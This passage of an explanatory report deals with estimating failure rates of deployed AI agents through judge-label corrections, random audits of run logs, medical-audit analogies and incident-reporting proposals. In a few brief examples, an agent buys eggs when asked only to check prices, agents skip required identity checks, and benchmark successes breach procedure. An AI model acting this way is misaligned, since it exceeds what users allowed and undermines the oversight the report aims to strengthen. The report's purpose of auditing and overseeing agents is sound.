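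According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), the tuned method saves a share of human labelling roughly equal to the squared correlation between the judge's labels and people's. By this formula, using the judge saves about 79% of the labelling when 20% of runs fail but only 27% when 1% do. In the 1% case, raising the judge's sensitivity to 100% would increase the saving to just 33%, while raising its specificity to 99.8% would increase it to 74%. A firm that wants to measure rare failures should therefore focus on reducing its judge's false alarms.

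Rogan–Gladen works better when the failure rate changes after people have finished labelling. Suppose the claims agent's failure rate rises from 1% to 3%, and the judge now flags 4.64% of runs. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 3%. With the old labels, the basic prediction-powered method would give 2.76%, and the tuned one about 1.5%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. An analyst who can keep labelling new random runs can use the tuned method instead, which is more precise.

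A firm that monitors its agent continuously may want to stop labelling as soon as the estimate looks precise enough, but ordinary confidence intervals aren't reliable if the results determine when to stop. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes intervals that remain valid in that case. Its method also uses the judge's labels to help choose which items people check.

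### Failures that no log reveals

Both methods correct the judge's labels to match people's, so any mistakes people make remain. People tend to overlook rare events. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) reports a field experiment that reduced such misses by giving labellers feedback on a balanced mix of positive and negative cases and asking them for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

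Even a careful reader can't find a failure that left no trace in the log. Suppose a customer asks whether a policy covers storm damage, and the agent wrongly says no. The customer thanks the agent and leaves, and the log looks like a successful run. If 1% of runs fail visibly and another 1% fail like this, perfect reviewers who read only the logs will report half the true rate. A judge that catches 90% of the visible failures has a sensitivity of 45% for all failures.

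Finding failures that the log doesn't show requires evidence from outside it. A firm can check whether a promised refund appears in its payment records, or whether a customer appealed within 90 days. But a customer who believes a wrong answer won't appeal, and some customers will appeal correct decisions. The best check is probably to have an expert redo a random subset of the cases from the original documents, without seeing the agent's answers.

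The firm can then correct the log reviewers' rate the same way as the judge's. If experts redo 1,000 random cases and find 10 failures that the log reviewers missed, and no false alarms, the firm should add one percentage point to its estimate, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. Having experts redo cases is expensive, but it is the only one of these methods that could detect the storm-damage mistake.

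### Comparing two firms

Suppose two insurers use identical agents. In 1% of runs the agent pays the wrong amount, and in another 3% it pays the right amount but skips a required identity check. One insurer counts only wrong payments and reports a 1% failure rate, while the other also counts skipped checks and reports 4%. Each insurer's reviewers are applying their own definition correctly, so no statistical correction will make the two rates comparable.

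Advani cites a finding by Cao and colleagues that 27% to 78% of reported successes on a customer-service benchmark involved a breach of procedure. When Tang and colleagues removed the detailed definitions from the instructions for their second check and kept only its main criterion, it accepted 74% of episodes instead of 56%. Of the 30 additional episodes they read, 27 were not genuine.

People also need practice with a definition before they apply it consistently. When Li and colleagues first tried their scheme for classifying agent failures, agreement was only about 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, largely because of borderline cases. In a later check of 150 failures from GitHub, two people independently applying the scheme reached 0.65 to 0.71. Firms should therefore settle the borderline cases in writing and agree on how long to follow up each run before anyone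 calculates a rate. Once they have seen the results, they can pick the definition that makes their agents look best.

A shared definition of failure doesn't make two firms' rates comparable if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose both insurers' agents fail in 1% of runs, but the judge's specificity is 98% at one and 97% at the other. The measured failure rates will be 2.88% and 3.87%. Correcting both with a specificity of 98% gives 1% and about 2.1%, so one agent appears to fail about twice as often as the other.

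Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an even larger distortion when comparing two language models on biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that assumed the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put Gemma 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

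Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when either rate is low or differs between systems. For the two insurers, this means having people label a random subset of runs at each firm. The same reviewers should label both subsets, if possible without knowing which firm each run came from, so that a difference between reviewers isn't mistaken for a difference between agents.

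## Who could carry out such a sample?

To sample agent runs, an organisation needs access to the logs, money for reviewers and a way to get reluctant firms to take part. Medical researchers have the most experience with this problem. They have measured how often treatment harms patients and how little of that harm gets reported.

### Reading randomly chosen hospital records

*Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) reports results from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which used a random sample of 31,429 records from about 2.7 million patients discharged from New York hospitals in 1984. Nurses and records analysts screened the records, and two doctors independently reviewed each one flagged, about a quarter of the total. The paper estimates that treatment injured 3.7% of patients badly enough to prolong their stay or leave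 them disabled at discharge, with a 95% interval from 3.2% to 4.2%.

Brennan and colleagues also checked how reliable their own reviews were. Supervisors rescreened 1% of the records, which showed that the first screening had a sensitivity of 89%. At two hospitals, a second team re-judged the flagged records and agreed with the first in 89% of cases on whether treatment had caused an injury. They agreed on negligence in 93% of cases, but after correcting for chance, agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Negligence is rare, so two reviewers who nearly always answer no will nearly always agree. Reviewers of a reliable agent's runs would have the same problem, because failures would also be rare.

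The researchers later went back to six hospitals for 326 missing records and found 154. Those patients had a lower injury rate, 2.5%, so leaving out the missing records probably hadn't made the overall rate look too low. That may not hold for agents, because a firm that refuses to open its logs has a stronger motive to conceal failures than a hospital that misplaces a file.

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (2011), Classen, Resar and colleagues compared three ways of finding harm in the same 795 randomly chosen hospital records. Trained reviewers who looked for clues such as an antidote or an abnormal lab result found 354 harmful events. An automated search of discharge codes found 35, and staff had voluntarily reported 4. The reviewers found about ten times as many events as the discharge code search, which fits the title, and almost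 90 times as many as staff had reported.

Serious harm also went unreported. A breakdown in American Medical News (2011) shows that the reviewers found 14 events that required life-saving treatment and 4 that ended in death, while the voluntary reports included none of either kind. All three hospitals had invested heavily in patient safety, so indifference doesn't explain the low reporting.

### An auditor with a list of every patient

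The closest model for agents is an official audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022). The office is the watchdog of the US health department, which runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. The office randomly selected 800 of the 1,076,344 patients listed in Medicare's billing file as discharged in October 2018, then dropped 30 because their hospital was under investigation or couldn't supply complete records. Of the other 770, treated at 629 hospitals, 25% had suffered harm, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

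This sample gives a good estimate of the national rate but a poor estimate of the trend. The office had found a rate of 27% for 2008, and it warns that its samples were too small to compare the two years effectively. It would have needed about 7,500 patients in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 27% to 25%.

The HHS Office of Inspector General then checked whether the hospitals knew about the harm. Its report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that the hospitals' own systems had missed half of the events, often because staff applied a narrow definition of harm. Hospitals must report certain types of harm to the authorities, but a companion report, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that they reported few of the events they had captured.

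The audit was possible because hospitals keep a detailed record of every patient and Medicare's bills list every stay, including those where nothing went wrong. Medicare also pays the hospitals, which probably helps explain why the office lost less than 4% of its sample.

For agents, model providers' usage records are a partial equivalent of the billing file. Providers keep these records to charge customers, even when they store no content. But the records count tokens or requests rather than agent runs, and they omit downloaded models that firms run on their own computers.

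### Drugs, aircraft and cars

Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects of drugs to national authorities. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review by Hazell and Shakir, collected 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared these reports with intensive searches for side effects. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

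In the middle half of the studies, under-reporting ranged from 82% to 98%, so the number needed to scale reported cases up to actual cases ranged from about 6 to 50. This multiplier could vary at least as much among agents as it does among drugs, so it would be a mistake to multiply every count of agent failures by 17 on the basis of the 94% figure.

Aviation has the most admired voluntary system. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, pays for the system and grants limited immunity to those who report. The system has received over two million reports since 1975, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. These reports reveal hazards but don't measure how often they occur. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in the aviation safety reference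 work SKYbrary, advises caution about statistical claims based only on how often something is reported.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA. One central system supplies most of the reports, but at least ten others contribute. A bird strike is a distinct physical event that often leaves visible traces, unlike an agent's wrong answer to a customer.

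| Reporting system | Estimated share of events captured |
|---|---|
| Voluntary reports at three US hospitals (Classen and colleagues) | 1% |
| Reports of drug reactions, median of 37 studies (*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*) | 6% |
| US hospitals' internal systems, later audit (HHS Office of Inspector General) | About 50% |
| Wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft (*Designing Incident Reporting Systems*) | 91% |

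The best example of a rate built from compulsory reports comes from self-driving cars, where Mengesha and colleagues divided reported crashes by estimated mileage. A regulator could copy this for agents by requiring firms to report how many times their agents run as well as their incidents. However, other people usually notice a crash, whereas even the firm that has to report an agent's mistake may not notice it.

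### Five candidates for agents

| Institution | Sampling frame | Main gap | Main cost | Would firms take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Traffic it may store and study | Resold and downloaded models, outcomes outside the log | Human reviewers | It means little work for them, but many forbid such use of their data |
| Independent auditor | Agents that each firm lists | Firms that refuse, agents nobody listed | Arranging access to each firm | They would learn about their own agents but risk exposure |
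| Statistical office | Business register | Failures that firms haven't noticed | Firms' time | Answers are confidential, but many firms lack the numbers |
| Regulator | Firms covered by its rules | Other firms, unnoticed failures | Enforcement | They must, but gain from defining failure narrowly |
| Insurer | Policyholders | Uninsured firms, losses nobody claims for | Verifying claims and run counts | Cover may get cheaper, or dearer |

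A model developer could start soonest, since it already has logs and automated judges. But outsiders would have little reason to trust a flattering result, because the developer could choose the definition of failure after seeing the data. An outside body could reduce this risk, without reading any customer's data, by setting the definition in advance and supplying the random numbers used to select the runs.

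Auditors working at a firm can check its logs against payment records and customers' appeals, so they would produce the best evidence about each run. Most of the expense would be in arranging access. If auditors read 20 runs at each of 200 firms, at 15 minutes a run and $100 an hour, the reading would cost $100,000. Arranging access would cost another $320,000 if it took two working days per firm. Reading more runs at the same firms would be cheap but would add little, because failures within a firm tend to be correlated.

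The auditors would also need adequate logs. For incident investigations, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers retain activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. A random sample would require the same material for every selected run, because a firm that saves logs only after something goes wrong has no record of successful runs.

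A firm that doesn't want an auditor can still check for common failures with a modest amount of work by sampling its own runs. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a Swedish hospital where reviewers read 20 random records every month for four years. If a firm reviewed its agent's runs on the same schedule and found no failures in any of the 960, it could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 0.3%, provided the agent hadn't changed.

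Statistical offices could survey ordinary firms that an incident database would never mention. A questionnaire would reveal only what each firm already knows, so the offices could also offer an auditor's visit to a random subset of the responding firms and use the results to correct the answers from the whole survey.

**Regulators** could legally require companies to report failures, which would solve the problem of refusal but give companies an incentive to find loopholes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes US state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies did not report these breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. A rule that excused companies from reporting "user errors" could similarly leave agent failures unreported.

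A duty to report incidents per run can also make careful firms look bad. Suppose two firms each have a million runs and 1,000 failures. One checks thoroughly and finds 800, while the other finds 50. Their reported rates are 0.08% and 0.005%, so the careful firm appears 16 times worse. A regulator could avoid this by making each firm check a random sample of its runs and report the number checked.

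An insurer can require run counts as a condition of cover, much as car insurers ask about mileage. The weakness of relying on insurers is that few injured people file claims. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the Harvard study's patients to malpractice claims. Of 280 patients injured by negligence, 8 had filed a claim, which gives a rate of about 1.5% after weighting.

Most claims in the sample concerned events in which the reviewers had found no negligent injury. The share of negligent injuries that led to a claim was therefore lower than the 13% suggested by New York's totals, an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims. An analyst who used claims against insurers' customers to count agent failures would probably miss most of the failures and include some events that weren't failures. Claims for a firm's own losses, such as a deleted database, might be more complete,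 because the firm knows about the loss and wants compensation.

No single candidate has all three of a good list of firms, access to the logs, and independence from the result. Dividing the work is probably the most promising approach, with a statistical office selecting the firms, auditors reading the runs, and developers supplying usage figures to help set the chances of selection. A government could begin with its own departments and contractors, where it can write access to the logs into the contract.

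### Protection for firms that take part

A promise of confidentiality is the simplest protection. Classen and colleagues agreed not to identify their three hospitals, and removed patients' identities from the data they extracted. But a promise alone may not be enough. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites evidence that people fear reprisals even when a reporting system is anonymous. It adds that reporting systems rarely succeed in combining learning with punishment, since the prospect of a fine deters reports. This is a good reason for someone other than the regulator to carry out the sample.

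NASA's system shows that confidentiality and immunity can work, but they don't guarantee participation. When the US railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI firms may be equally reluctant, because they compete over technical secrets more fiercely than airlines did and their staff rarely have unions to help run such a scheme.

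The public gives up less by granting immunity for a random sample than for a reporting system. If a firm has 100,000 runs and auditors read 20, the law only has to protect the firm from penalties for what the auditors find in those 20, and the firm remains fully liable for the rest. The immunity should not cover compensation, because a customer whose claim the agent wrongly refused still needs the money.

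Pooled publication means releasing only the combined rate for a group of firms. The group has to be large, and no member should dominate it. In a group of two, each firm can work out the other's rate by subtracting its own figures. If three insurers have 10,000, 20,000 and 970,000 runs, the pooled rate is in effect the largest insurer's rate. Each firm could privately receive a comparison of its own rate with the pooled rate in return for taking part.

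### Randomised response

Randomised response lets a firm answer a sensitive question without revealing its own answer. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the idea in 1965. In one later version, each firm privately rolls a die before answering whether its agents caused a serious loss last year. On a 1 it says yes, on a 2 it says no, and on anything else it tells the truth. The surveyor never sees the die, but knows how often each result comes up:

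estimated share = (observed share of yes answers − chance of a forced yes) / chance of a truthful answer

Suppose 30% of 1,000 firms say yes. The chance of a forced yes is 1/6 and the chance of a truthful answer is 4/6, so the estimated share of firms with a serious loss is (0.30 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 20%. About 44% of the firms that said yes had no serious loss, so a journalist or plaintiff who obtained one firm's answer could prove very little with it.

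Disguising the answers makes the estimate less precise. The margin of error is about ±4.3 percentage points, compared with ±2.5 if all the firms had answered a direct question honestly. The 1,000 disguised answers give about as much precision as 340 honest direct ones. The method is therefore worthwhile only if a direct question would produce many refusals or lies.

The method also depends on firms answering as the die instructs. A nervous firm may say no even after rolling a 1, which calls for a yes. If a tenth of the firms that should say yes say no instead, the observed share of yes answers falls to 27% and the estimate to 15.5%.

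A yes-or-no answer gives only a share of firms, but surveyors can disguise counts in a similar way. Each firm adds a random whole number from 0 to 200 to its number of failures and reports only the sum. The added numbers average 100, so subtracting 100 from the average report gives an estimate of the average number of failures. With 1,000 firms, the disguise adds an error of about ±3.6 failures to that estimate. Dividing the estimate by the average number of runs gives the rate of noticed failures per run.

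### Proposals for national reporting systems

Most current proposals concern incident reports rather than samples of runs. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining compulsory reports from organisations, voluntary reports, and reports from the public, all in a standard format. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, would at first limit compulsory reporting to narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest voluntary. They warn that broad or vague rules could discourage firms or overwhelm the system with poor data.

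The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, made a similar proposal for a US national database in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that firms would have to report deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, among other things, and could choose to report near misses and operational failures. The article mentions an agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices. Reporting a case like that would presumably be voluntary, and few firms would do it.

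Such a database would improve on collections of news stories, because firms could describe causes that outsiders can't see. Calculating a failure rate from it would still require an estimate of the share of failures that reach it, which a random sample could supply. If auditors found 200 failures in sampled runs and 12 were also in the database, the database would contain about 6% of failures, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 10%. Repeating the comparison every year would show whether a rise in reports came from more failures or better reporting.

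Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome and might yield little useful information. He favours a focus on critical incidents, and adds that a proposal that exposes firms to lawsuits would stand little chance. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replies that a firm that took part and fixed its faults would have evidence that it had acted reasonably. But a plaintiff could use the same record against a firm that took part and didn't fix its faults.

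The objection about burden is weaker against a sample. The health department's auditors needed records for only 800 of more than a million patients, so most hospitals had to supply records for only one or two. Sampling would also burden the government. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, and argue that even well-designed rules can fail without staff and money.

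Agents' logs contain medical details, bank records and trade secrets belonging to people who never agreed to an audit. Auditors can read the logs on the firm's premises and take away only a verdict for each run. This protects their privacy better than copying the logs to a national database, but outsiders can't recheck the verdicts. A second auditor could reread a random tenth of the runs at the firm before the firm deletes the logs.

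Firms may worry that customers or journalists will use the results to rank vendors. With 20 runs per firm, such a ranking would be mostly noise. If the agents at 200 firms all failed in 1% of runs, about 36 firms would show a failure rate of 5% or more and the rest would show none. The health department's audit avoided this problem by sampling, on average, little more than one patient per hospital, which gave a national rate but no basis for comparing hospitals. Buyers have a legitimate interest in knowing which agent fails less often, but finding out would take a separate study with thousands of runs from each vendor, similar tasks and one definition of failure.
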